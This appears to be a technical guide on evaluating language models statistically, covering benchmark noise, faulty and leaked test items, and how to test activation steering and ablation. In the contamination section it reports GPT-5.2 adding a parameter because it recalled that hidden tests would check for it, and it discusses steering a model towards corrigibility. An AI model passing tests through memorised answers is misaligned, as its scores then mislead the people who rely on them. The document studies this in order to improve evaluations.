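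A small net difference in score can hide many changed answers, as in the comparison of inference engines. Singh compared two ways of compressing the model Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The scores were only 0.58 points apart, but on 9.1% of the problems the first version was right and the second wrong, and on 8.5% the reverse was true. In a collection of 1,707 public comparisons between compressed models and their originals, 145 showed identical accuracy, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. Some of these changes may not matter, because even an unchanged model can get different questions right from one run to the next. Running the original twice shows how many such changes to expect.

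Few published claims allow readers to check any of this. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was about as good as the original. None stated a margin in advance or came with question-level results for the tests it relied on. The claims may still be true, and 16 sources can't represent the whole field.

### Testing many changes at once

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in 5% of cases where there is no real difference. If a researcher tests ten harmless changes and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

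$$1-0.95^{10}=0.40.$$

The same arithmetic applies when one change is tested on ten benchmarks. If the improvement from 70% to 74% was the best of ten results, its probability of 3.6% is weak evidence.

The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of the ten has to reach 0.5%. The Holm procedure, which is less strict, compares the smallest probability with 5% divided by ten, the next with 5% divided by nine, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Both methods remain valid if the comparisons aren't independent, which is often the case because all ten may use the same run of the original model. If that run scored low by chance, every change can look like an improvement.

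Leaderboards involve many comparisons too. Chandrahas reanalysed the MMLU scores of nine models and corrected for all 36 pairwise comparisons. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking weren't statistically significant. A researcher can avoid much of this problem by naming one main comparison in advance and labelling the rest as exploratory.

### These questions or questions like them

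A score can support a claim about how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, or about how well it would do across the larger population of similar questions. In its report NIST AI 800-3, published in February 2026, NIST calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy", according to the summary in NIST's *New Report*.

In the worked example, if the models answer deterministically, the changed model's 4-point lead on those 300 questions has no sampling error. The standard error of 1.7 points applies to the claim that it would also do better on other questions. If the answers vary, benchmark accuracy has an error too, but the evaluator can make it as small as they like by repeating the runs. Repeated runs can't remove the error in generalized accuracy that comes from having only 300 questions. NIST notes that two models can therefore differ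 significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

NIST recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, a standard method in other fields that few AI evaluators use. In a simple version, the probability $p_{ij}$ that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly depends on the model's ability $a_j$ and the question's difficulty $d_i$:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=a_j-d_i.$$

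A model with ability 1 has a 50% chance on a question of difficulty 1 and an 88% chance on one of difficulty −1. The method treats the difficulties as a random sample from a wider distribution and estimates them from all the models' answers together.

NIST applied this method to 22 models on three benchmarks. When its assumptions fitted the data, its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from ordinary averages but had narrower confidence intervals. Unlike an average, the method also showed that the chemistry questions in GPQA Diamond were especially hard for the models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models. An unexpectedly difficult question may have a faulty reference answer, so the difficulty estimates can help evaluators decide which questions to check.

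Separating the sources of variation helps an evaluator with a limited budget decide whether to add questions or collect more answers to the same ones. The models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tests. On word problems about simple tables, they tended to be consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others, so an evaluator would learn more from new questions. On a task about whether arguments are logically valid, their answers to the same question varied more, so repeated answers would be more informative.

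Mixed models require more assumptions than averages. One is that the questions are a random sample, which is rarely true of a benchmark. If its writers chose problems with short answers because those are easy to grade, no calculation on the results will show how a language model does on problems with long answers.

### How few questions can rank models

Large benchmarks are expensive to run, so some evaluators use a "micro-benchmark", a subset of as few as ten questions. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, tested whether such subsets rank models in the same order as the full benchmark. They used saved results for 366 models on MMLU and 470 on three other benchmarks, and compared random selection with several methods that choose informative questions. For each subset, they found the smallest difference between two models' full-benchmark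 accuracy at which the subset ranked them correctly at least 80% of the time.

With ten questions, no selection method could reliably rank two models less than 3 points apart on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro, 6 on BIG-Bench Hard or 6.5 on GPQA. Most methods needed much larger gaps. Ten randomly chosen MMLU questions required a gap of 20 points. On BIG-Bench Hard, the tinyBenchmarks method required a gap of 16 points with ten questions, 4 with 100 and 1 with 1,000.

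On the three larger benchmarks, random selection was about as good as the other methods once the sample reached roughly 250 questions, when the gap had fallen to about 2 points. With fewer questions, careful selection can help, especially Anchor Points, which groups questions that models tend to answer alike and picks one from each group. But Anchor Points needs results from many earlier models, and it was the worst method with 1,000 questions.

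Similar models are the hardest to rank. Among 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters, 51% of the pairs were within 5 points of each other on MMLU-Pro, too close for any 25-question subset to rank reliably. Ten well-chosen questions can still separate a very strong model from a very weak one. But ranking pairs correctly 80% of the time is a lenient standard, because it allows one wrong ranking in five, and a researcher who wants significance at the 5% level needs more questions. Both models also need to answer the same subset, or one may get easier questions.

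### Faulty questions

All these calculations assume the grading is correct. Suppose a model can answer 90% of 300 questions, but a tenth of the reference answers are wrong and the grader rejects every correct answer to those questions. The model scores about 81%, with a 95% interval of roughly 77% to 85%. The true value of 90% lies outside the interval. Adding more questions of the same quality would only narrow the interval, and a framework repeats the same faults exactly in every run.

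SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024, was supposed to be free of such faults. In each problem, hidden tests determine whether the model's bug fix works. Experienced engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three reviewers for each, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described a second audit, which covered 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that the model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each of these, and 59.4% of them had serious faults.

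In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. The tests for one problem imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a working fix with a different function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. For example, one description covered a single bug in a mathematics package, but the tests came from a change that fixed three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

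The 59.4% is a share of the 138 problems OpenAI reviewed, which it selected because o3 often failed them. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The 362 problems outside the review are unlikely to have tests that reject every correct fix, since o3 solved them consistently. Their tests could still accept incorrect fixes, which a review of failures can't detect.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them for closer review. AI agents with access to the code examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher then made the final decision, classifying 200 (27.4% of the 731) as broken. Separately, five engineers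 reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 broken ones (34.1%). Neither review covered the tasks that the filter passed.

Some faults also appeared in SWE-bench Verified, such as overly strict tests and prompts that omitted requirements. Other prompts pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour, and some tests checked too little, so incomplete fixes passed. The engineers chose this last fault as the most common one for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

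The best models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that scores 80.3% fails about 144 tasks, so it must pass at least 56 of the 200 that the agents classified as broken. Lenient tests may explain some of these passes, and leaked answers or lucky guesses about unstated requirements could explain others, so a high score doesn't show that a benchmark is sound.

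Mathematics problems with a single correct answer can be faulty too. Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, and reviewed it in 2026. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the problems, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the final figure as 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338 in the version released on 12 June.

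Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that every model scored higher on the corrected version, with similar rankings. The old scores therefore still ranked the models fairly well but understated how much mathematics the models could do.

### Leaked answers

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include test questions or their answers. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test, but a fifth of the problems leaked and it gets all of those right. Its score rises to 68%, which puts it ahead of a model that solves 65% without having seen any answers. The standard error doesn't show the problem, because a model can recall leaked answers consistently.

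SWE-bench is especially exposed to leaked answers because its problems come from public software projects that model developers also use for training. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the audit had identified as almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, although the description didn't ask for it. In its reasoning, the model recalled that this parameter might have arrived in version 4.1 of the software or a little later, and it added the parameter because hidden tests would check for it. Its knowledge of the project's history gave it information about code that didn't yet exist when the bug was reported.

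To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every problem in the set, with up to 15 attempts to draw out what each model had memorised. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one problem. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method for another and quoted a comment from the code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a problem's description and fix from its identification number alone. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them in its questions, so a second model checked the strongest cases for such leaks. People also reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

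This is good evidence that all three companies' models had seen some of the answers. OpenAI didn't publish how many points the leaks added to each model's score, so nobody can subtract them. A model may also have learned from a problem it can't recite, or may recite a fix it could have worked out anyway.

An agent with web access may also find answers during the test, either in the original dataset or on pages that republish parts of it, as The Decoder notes in its account of Epoch AI's analysis. Blocking known pages helps, but evaluators should still search the transcripts for copied answers.

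### The limits of private test sets

Keeping questions private makes leaks less likely, but somebody always has access. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and owns them. OpenAI also has the solutions, except those to a separate group of 50 problems, for which it receives only the questions. Its competitors have neither the questions nor the solutions. Access isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, and in June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score on the corrected benchmark. But outsiders can't verify how a company uses the solutions it holds, so the 50 problems whose solutions are withheld provide the fairer comparison.

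Keeping a test private also makes its faults harder to find. Epoch AI can't share the commissioned problems without OpenAI's permission, so outside readers couldn't check them for errors. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 and released the corrected version 19 months later. Publication doesn't guarantee a quick correction either, since the faults in SWE-bench Verified took more than a year to emerge. But when a test is public, anyone can check the examples in an audit.

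When an evaluator tests a hosted model, the questions reach the company's servers even if the answers don't. Test creators can replace the questions regularly, but this makes scores from different dates harder to compare. They can also put the data behind a password and add a "canary string", a unique piece of text that lets developers filter the files out of their training data. The string works only if developers filter for it and nobody copies the questions without it.

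Another approach is to use problems that nobody has solved, since there is no answer to leak until someone publishes one. Epoch AI has assembled 68 open mathematical problems written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. The proof checker removes most doubts about grading, but the problem must still be stated correctly. Epoch AI had an AI system write the Lean versions of 18 problems and warns that errors may remain. If a Lean statement is accidentally easier to prove than the real conjecture, Lean will accept a valid proof that doesn't solve the original problem.

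## How a change inside a model is tested with task scores

When researchers compare a model with an altered copy of itself, faulty questions and leaked answers distort the result less than usual, because both versions face the same ones. Leaked answers can still mislead. If the model has memorised an answer and the alteration disrupts its recall, the score falls even though the ability the test should measure may be intact. The comparison also needs more than two runs, because almost any large enough disturbance inside a model can change its scores.

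### Steering, ablation and weight editing

At each layer, a model represents each token as a list of numbers, its activation $h$. In Pythia-160m, a small open model, the list has 768 numbers. Steering adds a direction $v$, a list of the same length, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Later layers then compute with $h'$ instead of $h$. Suppose $h$ has only two numbers, with $h=(3,1)$, $v=(0.6,0.8)$ and $\alpha=5$. Then $h'=(6,5)$. Since $v$ has length 1, the dot product $h\cdot v$ gives the amount of $h$ that lies along $v$. Steering raises this amount from 2.6 to 7.6, and a negative $\alpha$ would lower it.

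A common way to find $v$ is to collect activations from texts that show a behaviour and from texts that don't, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for steering methods (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), sets the strength $\alpha$ to a factor times the largest activation observed along the direction. With a factor of 1, the push is about as large as the strongest natural example.

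Ablation removes something instead. To ablate a direction of length 1, the software subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v.$$

In the example, this gives $(1.44,-1.08)$, which is perpendicular to $v$. Researchers can also ablate a whole component by setting its output to zero or to its average over many texts.

Weight editing changes a model's stored weights, replacing a matrix $W$ with $W+\Delta W$. An edited model can be saved and loaded like any other, whereas steering works only while the software intervenes in each computation. An ablation can also be made as a weight edit. If $v$ is a unit vector, replacing $W$ with $W-v(v^{\top}W)$ removes the component along $v$ from that matrix's output.

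### Connecting the altered model to a framework

An altered model can enter OpenAI Evals through a completion function. In lm-evaluation-harness, a custom backend can also supply the probabilities for log-likelihood scoring, but steering needs no custom code because the framework has a backend for it. Sutawika and colleagues list it in the release notes for version 0.4.8, and EleutherAI dates it to March 2025. The user selects the model type `steered` and supplies a file with the layer, vector, strength and type of action:

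```
lm_eval --model steered \
    --model_args steer_path=my_vector.pt,pretrained=EleutherAI/pythia-160m \
    --tasks hellaswag
```

The file can instead point to a feature in a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Each feature has a direction, and researchers often label the features with short descriptions. The tutorial *Easily Evaluate SAE-Steered Models with EleutherAI* uses a feature for dogs in Google's open model Gemma-2-2B. The feature's largest observed activation was 125.39, and the tutorial sets the strength to 240, nearly twice that.

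Version 0.4.12 renamed the Python class behind this option from SteeredHF to SteeredModel. Sutawika and colleagues list this as a breaking change because scripts that import the old name stop working.

Users can test edited weights by giving lm-evaluation-harness the path to the local folder that holds them. The harness also accepts LoRA adapters, small sets of trained weights that modify a larger model. The saved record of a steered run includes the path to the steering file, but someone could later overwrite that file, so researchers should also keep a copy of it.

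The steering option runs on Hugging Face's Transformers library, so the original model should be tested with that library too. One way to do this is to run it through the steering backend with the steering strength set to zero. This also checks the steering code, since the answers should match those the model gives without the steering backend.

Users usually can't run such experiments through a hosted API, which returns text and sometimes probabilities but doesn't let them read or change the model's activations. Wu and colleagues tested open models because their evaluation has to read and control a model's internal representations. The company that runs a closed model could do the experiment itself or offer steering as a feature. Unless it offers steering, outsiders have to use open models, and their results may not apply to the strongest closed ones.

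### The runs a comparison needs

Suppose a researcher wants a chat model to stop agreeing with users' false beliefs and has found a direction that seems to represent agreement. The researcher subtracts it from the activations and runs the same tests on four versions of the model. The prompts, grader, engine and other settings stay the same, except for the added instruction in the last version. These results are invented:

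| Version | Accepts a false belief | Accepts a true belief | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 96% | 80% correct |
| Steered | 15% | 81% | 74% correct |
| Random direction of equal length | 38% | 95% | 79% correct |
| Prompt asking the model to correct mistakes | 20% | 94% | 80% correct |

The first column is the on-target test. Steering reduces the acceptance of false beliefs by 25 points, while a push of the same size in a random direction reduces it by 2. The effect seems to depend on the direction. One random direction could have an unusual effect by chance, so testing several is better.

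The other columns show off-target effects. The steered model also rejects more true beliefs, so part of its apparent success comes from disagreeing more often in general. A test with only false beliefs would not reveal this. The prompt achieves most of the improvement with almost no loss elsewhere, so a developer who only wants better behaviour would probably choose the prompt.

The comparison could change with the steering strength. At half the strength, steering might reduce acceptance of false beliefs to 20% and lower the mathematics score by only one point. Researchers therefore need to run all the tests at several strengths and compare the side effects of different methods at strengths where their on-target effects are equal. They should choose the final strength using a separate set of questions.

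When an off-target score falls, the model's answers also need to be checked. Singh changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from one model's saved text, and the model's score on the mathematics test GSM8K rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. A vector that changes only the layout of answers could therefore appear to reduce mathematical ability.

*VERS* (2026), a study of steering in reasoning models, used a random vector as a control on long answers. Repetition decreased over the course of the steered answers but stayed flat with the random vector, so a general disturbance is unlikely to explain the decrease. To test whether the effects of steering build up, *VERS* also ran the same finished answers through the model with and without the intervention and compared the probability of each token. The probability changed by a median factor of 793 at tokens directly after a steered point, which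 made up about 1% of the total. For 99.1% of the remaining tokens, the ratio of the two probabilities was between 0.8 and 1.2. This is good evidence that the altered activations had little effect on later tokens in a fixed text. In ordinary use, though, one changed word can lead the model to write a different continuation.

### Steering that works only in multiple choice

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, argued that evaluations of steering lacked four properties. A good evaluation should:

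- test open-ended writing, in a context similar to the intended use
- take account of the probabilities the model gives to its tokens
- allow comparisons between different behaviours
- include an informative baseline, such as the original model.

Their example of the first concerns corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct or change it. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards corrigibility and asked whether it would authorise a change to its programming that would make its tone more formal. When the prompt listed "yes" and "no" as options A and B, the steered model chose A. Without the options, it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation.

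One pair of answers can't show how often this happens, but the steering method may explain it. Contrastive Activation Addition builds its vector from multiple-choice prompts, so the vector may partly capture how to choose an option rather than a general willingness to accept changes. Pres and colleagues tested this method at only one strength, so stronger steering might have worked in open-ended text.

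Their example of the second property concerns short-sighted preferences. The prompt offered a new car now or a better one in a year, and ended partway through a sentence in which a far-sighted person states a preference. The model, steered towards short-sightedness, continued with "latter", the patient choice. But "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39. A grader given only this answer would score the steering as a failure, although another random draw could easily have produced "immediate".

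To measure such shifts, Pres and colleagues took 50 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours and compared the log-likelihoods of continuations before and after steering. GPT-4 had written the continuations, some matching the behaviour and others opposing it. Steering towards truthfulness with a method called Inference-Time Intervention made truthful continuations more likely and false ones less likely, by 0.08 each on their rescaled measure. These averages cover the quarter of the samples where the original model's preference was weakest. Steering towards corrigibility lowered the same measure by 0.01 for corrigible continuations and by 0.04 for opposing ones. Steering towards short-sightedness made both kinds less likely.

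This measure can detect changes that a single sampled answer may not show. But it scores text that GPT-4 wrote, so it only partly meets the paper's requirement to test open-ended writing. A model can assign a corrigible answer a higher probability than before and still never write one.

### AxBench

AxBench tests steering on a larger scale and in free text. Wu and colleagues took its 500 concepts from the labels of sparse autoencoder features. For each concept, they sampled ten instructions from Alpaca-Eval, and the steered model answered each in up to 128 tokens. A model might have to answer an ordinary request while mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge.

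A judge model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($C$), its relevance to the instruction ($I$) and its fluency ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$S=\frac{3}{\frac{1}{C}+\frac{1}{I}+\frac{1}{F}}.$$

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give $3/(0.5+1+0.5)=1.5$. If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0, as with ratings of 2, 2 and 0. An ordinary average would give these two examples 1.67 and 1.33, so unreadable text about the right subject would score almost as well as a good answer. The harmonic mean prevents this, but a 0 can mean either that steering had no effect or that it destroyed the text. Readers need the three separate ratings to tell which happened.

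Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each steering method. They used half of the instructions to choose the best strength for each concept and the other half for the final score. The experiments covered two layers each in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. These are the average scores, out of a possible 2:

| Method | What it does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds an instruction that another model wrote for the concept | 0.894 |
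| LoReFT | Trains a small change to the activations | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | Trains all the weights (tested only on 20 concepts in the 2B model) | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Trains a small change to the weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for both detecting and steering | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts one average activation from another | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Uses the direction of the labelled feature | 0.165 |
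| Linear probe | Uses a direction trained to detect the concept | 0.098 |

Prompting scored highest on average, and its lead was larger in the 9B model. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, came close to prompting at one layer of the 2B model, with 0.633 against 0.698. In the 9B model, it scored at most 0.630, while prompting scored about 1.07. For every steering method, increasing the steering strength made the answers less relevant to the instructions.

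A direction that detects a concept well doesn't necessarily work well for steering. The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but one of the weakest for steering.

Some of the sparse autoencoders' poor result may come from their automatically generated labels. Wu and colleagues note that such labels often describe particular words instead of broader ideas. If a label is wrong, the feature can steer the model correctly and still get a low concept rating. The results therefore apply to these features with these labels.

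### Which side effects narrower tests missed

AxBench measures only two kinds of side effect, loss of relevance and loss of fluency. A steered model could write fluent, relevant answers and still have become worse at mathematics or more willing to help with a crime. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, introduced a wider suite, SteerScope, in October 2026. It has 15 measures, of which one covers the strength of the target concept and eleven cover side effects:

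| Area | Side effects measured |
|---|---|
| Language quality | Fluency |
| Task capabilities | Relevance to the instruction, following checkable instructions (IFEval), knowledge (MMLU), easy mathematics (MATH), language understanding (SuperGLUE) |
| Safety and reliability | Harmful answers to jailbreak prompts, refusals of harmless requests, social bias in ambiguous and in clear situations (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) |

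The other three measures show how well steering carries over to other languages, how much training data a method needs, and how much its success depends on which examples it gets.

Yang and colleagues tested 19 activation steering methods and four baselines, consisting of two kinds of prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning. They used 500 concepts in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 50 concepts for the more expensive tests and 20 for full fine-tuning. All methods faced the same questions for each concept. To combine the side effects, the researchers expressed each loss as a share of the measure's full range, $d_j$, and averaged the eleven:

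$$D=\frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}d_j.$$

No activation steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than the main prompting baseline without causing more side effects on this average. The strongest competitor on AxBench's measures was A-PSR, which learns a direction at every layer and adjusts the strength from token to token. In the 9B model, it raised the concept rating by 1.30 points on the 0–2 scale, with an average side effect of 0.12. In the 2B model, the figures were 1.20 and 0.11.

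An average of 0.12 means the measures worsened by 12% of their range on average. It could come from equal losses on all eleven measures, or from losses of 44% on three and no change on the others. Improvements on some measures can also cancel losses on others.

Results for 50 text concepts in the 9B model show why AxBench alone could favour A-PSR. Each value is a change from the unsteered model on the 0–2 scale, for English instructions:

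| Method | Gain in concept rating | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Gain in AxBench-style overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 |
| Prompt written for the concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| Fixed prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

A-PSR has the highest overall score, so an evaluator who used only these measures would rank it above prompting. Its advantage disappears when the evaluator counts the wider range of side effects. The two prompts also differ greatly. The fixed prompt tells the model to include the concept even if the answer makes no sense, and relevance drops by 0.51. A researcher who used only that prompt as a baseline would make steering look better than it is.

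Pushing the activations along a random direction had almost no effect, which suggests that the other methods' side effects don't come from just disturbing the model. But under AxBench's scaling, the same factor gives a smaller push along a direction where the model's activations are small. Unless the pushes have the same absolute length, a random control can seem harmless only because its push was smaller.

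Refusals of harmless requests were the clearest example of a side effect that other tests can miss. Yang and colleagues ranked the methods by each kind of damage, and the ranking by refusals correlated weakly or negatively with most of the others. A method that preserves knowledge and fluency may therefore still make a model refuse more harmless requests.

Weak steering with some methods slightly raised the 2B model's accuracy on MMLU, an off-target test, but the gains disappeared or turned into losses when the researchers reversed the steering direction. Reversing the direction is a useful extra control because it keeps the steering strength the same, and here it indicates that the gains depended on the direction.

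Side effects were also larger when the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish than when they were in English. HyperSteer, which uses a second network to generate steering vectors from descriptions, raised the concept rating in the 2B model by about 0.80 in both English and the other languages. But the loss of relevance rose from 0.34 in English to 0.72 in the other languages, and the loss of fluency rose from 0.16 to 0.45. A test that checked only whether the concept appeared would have missed these differences.

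The result depends little on the choice to weight all eleven side effects equally. Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights. When all sets were equally likely, in 99.8% of cases for the 2B model and 99.9% for the 9B model, no other method beat the main prompting baseline on both concept strength and side effects. When they favoured sets that put most of the weight on a few measures, the figures fell to 89% and 92%. A user who cares almost only about one side effect may therefore find a steering method that does better than the prompt.

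Both models come from the same family and date from 2024. Methods that intervene at a single layer used layer 20, which is about 77% of the way through the smaller model and 48% through the larger one, so differences between the two models may partly reflect depth. The targets were concepts that the model had to mention, a task well suited to prompts. The comparison might turn out differently for behaviours that a model resists when asked, and such behaviours are one reason researchers became interested in steering.

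### Changed answers behind an unchanged average

An off-target score can stay the same while many individual answers change. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) showed this for compressed models and proposed reporting "flips", the share of answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The numbers of flips in each direction were nearly equal, so accuracy hardly changed even though users could receive noticeably different answers.

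Singh's later collection of compressed models shows the same pattern, with a median share of changed marks about five times the median change in accuracy. These results are for compression, but gains and losses can also cancel out under steering.

A direct example for an internal intervention comes from *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026). The researchers suppressed one word of a prompt by zeroing the stored values that later tokens use to refer back to it. They did this with Qwen-3.5-4B on the GSM8K questions where their method had found a suitable word. The final answer changed in 23.0% of cases:

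- 13.5% went from wrong to right.
- 4.6% went from right to wrong.
- The remaining 4.9% went from one wrong answer to another.

The score rose by 8.9 points, less than half the percentage of answers that changed. Counting flips would capture answers that changed between right and wrong, but miss those that changed from one wrong answer to another. A researcher studying behaviour as well as accuracy therefore needs to compare the answers themselves.

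Steering doesn't always change so many answers. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026) steered two small models towards memorisation or reasoning and usually found flip rates below a few percent. The rates were higher in languages with little training data, a difference that an average over all languages would hide.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* also recommends KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved. If the original model gives option $k$ a probability of $p_k$ and the altered model gives it $q_k$, then

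$$D_{KL}=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

Suppose a question has two options, and the probability of the right one falls from 0.51 to 0.49. The answer flips, but the divergence is only 0.0008. If the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.70, the answer stays right and the divergence is 0.20. Flips therefore show which answers changed, while divergence can detect a drop in the right answer's probability before the answer changes. Neither divergence nor the total number of flips shows whether the model got better or worse, so a report should list answers that became right separately from those that became wrong. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) extends the comparison of such measures from multiple choice to coding, tool use and mathematics, again for compressed models.

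Researchers also need to compare either measure with its value for two ordinary runs of the original model. If 6% of marks differ between those runs, a flip rate of 7% after steering is little evidence of an effect.

### What the protocol can establish about behaviour

A before-and-after test is an experiment, so it can support a causal claim. In the example about false beliefs, the researcher changed the activations and kept everything else the same. If a paired test rules out chance, the researcher can conclude that this vector, at this strength, made this model accept fewer false beliefs on this test. The comparison with random directions supports the claim that the choice of direction mattered. The comparison with a prompt shows whether steering improved on prompting by enough to justify the extra work.

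A claim about how a model behaves in a given situation needs evidence from that situation. A result from multiple-choice questions doesn't establish what the model will write in conversation, and a result in English doesn't establish the side effects of steering in Korean. A claim that steering did no harm needs a maximum acceptable drop in score, set in advance for each off-target test, and it covers only the abilities those tests measure.

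The number of tests needed depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to know whether a direction affects agreement at all can use a narrow set of tests with good controls. A company that plans to release the steered model to customers needs a much wider set, including harmful requests, harmless requests that the model might refuse, and long conversations. Neither set of scores shows that the direction represents agreement inside the model, because different internal changes can produce the same answers.

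## Why a task score does not show what changed inside the model

A framework calculates a score from a model's outputs on a finite set of prompts. The activations and weights don't enter the calculation, so two models with the same outputs on those prompts get the same score, however differently they compute them. If $f_M(x)$ is the output of model $M$ on prompt $x$, then for any fixed grader

$$f_{M_1}(x_i)=f_{M_2}(x_i)\ \text{for}\ i=1,\ldots,n \quad\Rightarrow\quad s(M_1,c)=s(M_2,c).$$

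Two small models can both score 100% on single-digit sums even if one has memorised all 100 of them and the other adds digit by digit and carries. Three-digit sums would distinguish them, but a longer test doesn't always help, because some internal differences never affect the output. For example, one common kind of artificial neuron passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise gives zero. Doubling the weights that lead into such a neuron and halving those that lead out of it leaves the model's output unchanged on every prompt, since $\tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,2x)=\max(0,x)$.

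Even so, researchers often draw conclusions about a model's internals from its scores. They may infer that a component is unimportant, that their explanation of it is right, or that an edit has removed some knowledge.

### "The score did not move, so the component does not matter"

A task score can stay the same after a component is ablated because another component does the same job. Suppose two components each add 3 to the logit of the right answer, which needs only 2 from them to be chosen. Ablating either one leaves the answer unchanged, so a researcher who tests them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters, although the model fails when both are ablated.

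Language models also show self-repair, in which later components change their output after an ablation and make up for part of the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model at Google DeepMind and 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally.

Each layer of such a model adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, and the final total determines the logits. Researchers can so calculate how much one layer contributes directly to the logit of the most probable token. McGrath and colleagues compared this direct contribution with the drop in the logit when they replaced the layer's output with its output on a different prompt. They expected the drop to be at least as large as the direct contribution, because the replacement could also disrupt later layers, but for most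 layers and prompts it was smaller.

Two kinds of later component compensated for part of the loss. In one example, ablating the attention part of layer 18 made the attention part of layer 20 contribute more. Some late MLP layers, which process each token separately, normally lower the logit of the most probable token, and they lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle of the network, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, ablating a layer that contributes 2 to the logit would lower it by only 0.6. If the right answer led by 1.5, it would still have the highest logit, and accuracy wouldn't change.

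Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, so Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). They found self-repair in several model families on ordinary text, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the later components overcompensated, and the model predicted the next token better without the head.

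They attribute perhaps 30% of the repair to normalisation, the step that divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, $S$. Ablating a useful head usually makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, $S'$, which amplifies everything that remains. If the head contributed $d$ to a logit $z$, and its replacement contributes nothing, the change is

$$\Delta z=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)z-\frac{S}{S'}\,d.$$

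With $z=15$, $d=0.5$ and $S/S'=1.02$, the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The drop is less than half the expected size, even though no other component has taken over the head's function.

A well-studied example of backup heads comes from GPT-2 small, an early open model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and three heads contribute heavily to that prediction. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that the right name's logit is normally 2.57 higher than the wrong name's. Ablating all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

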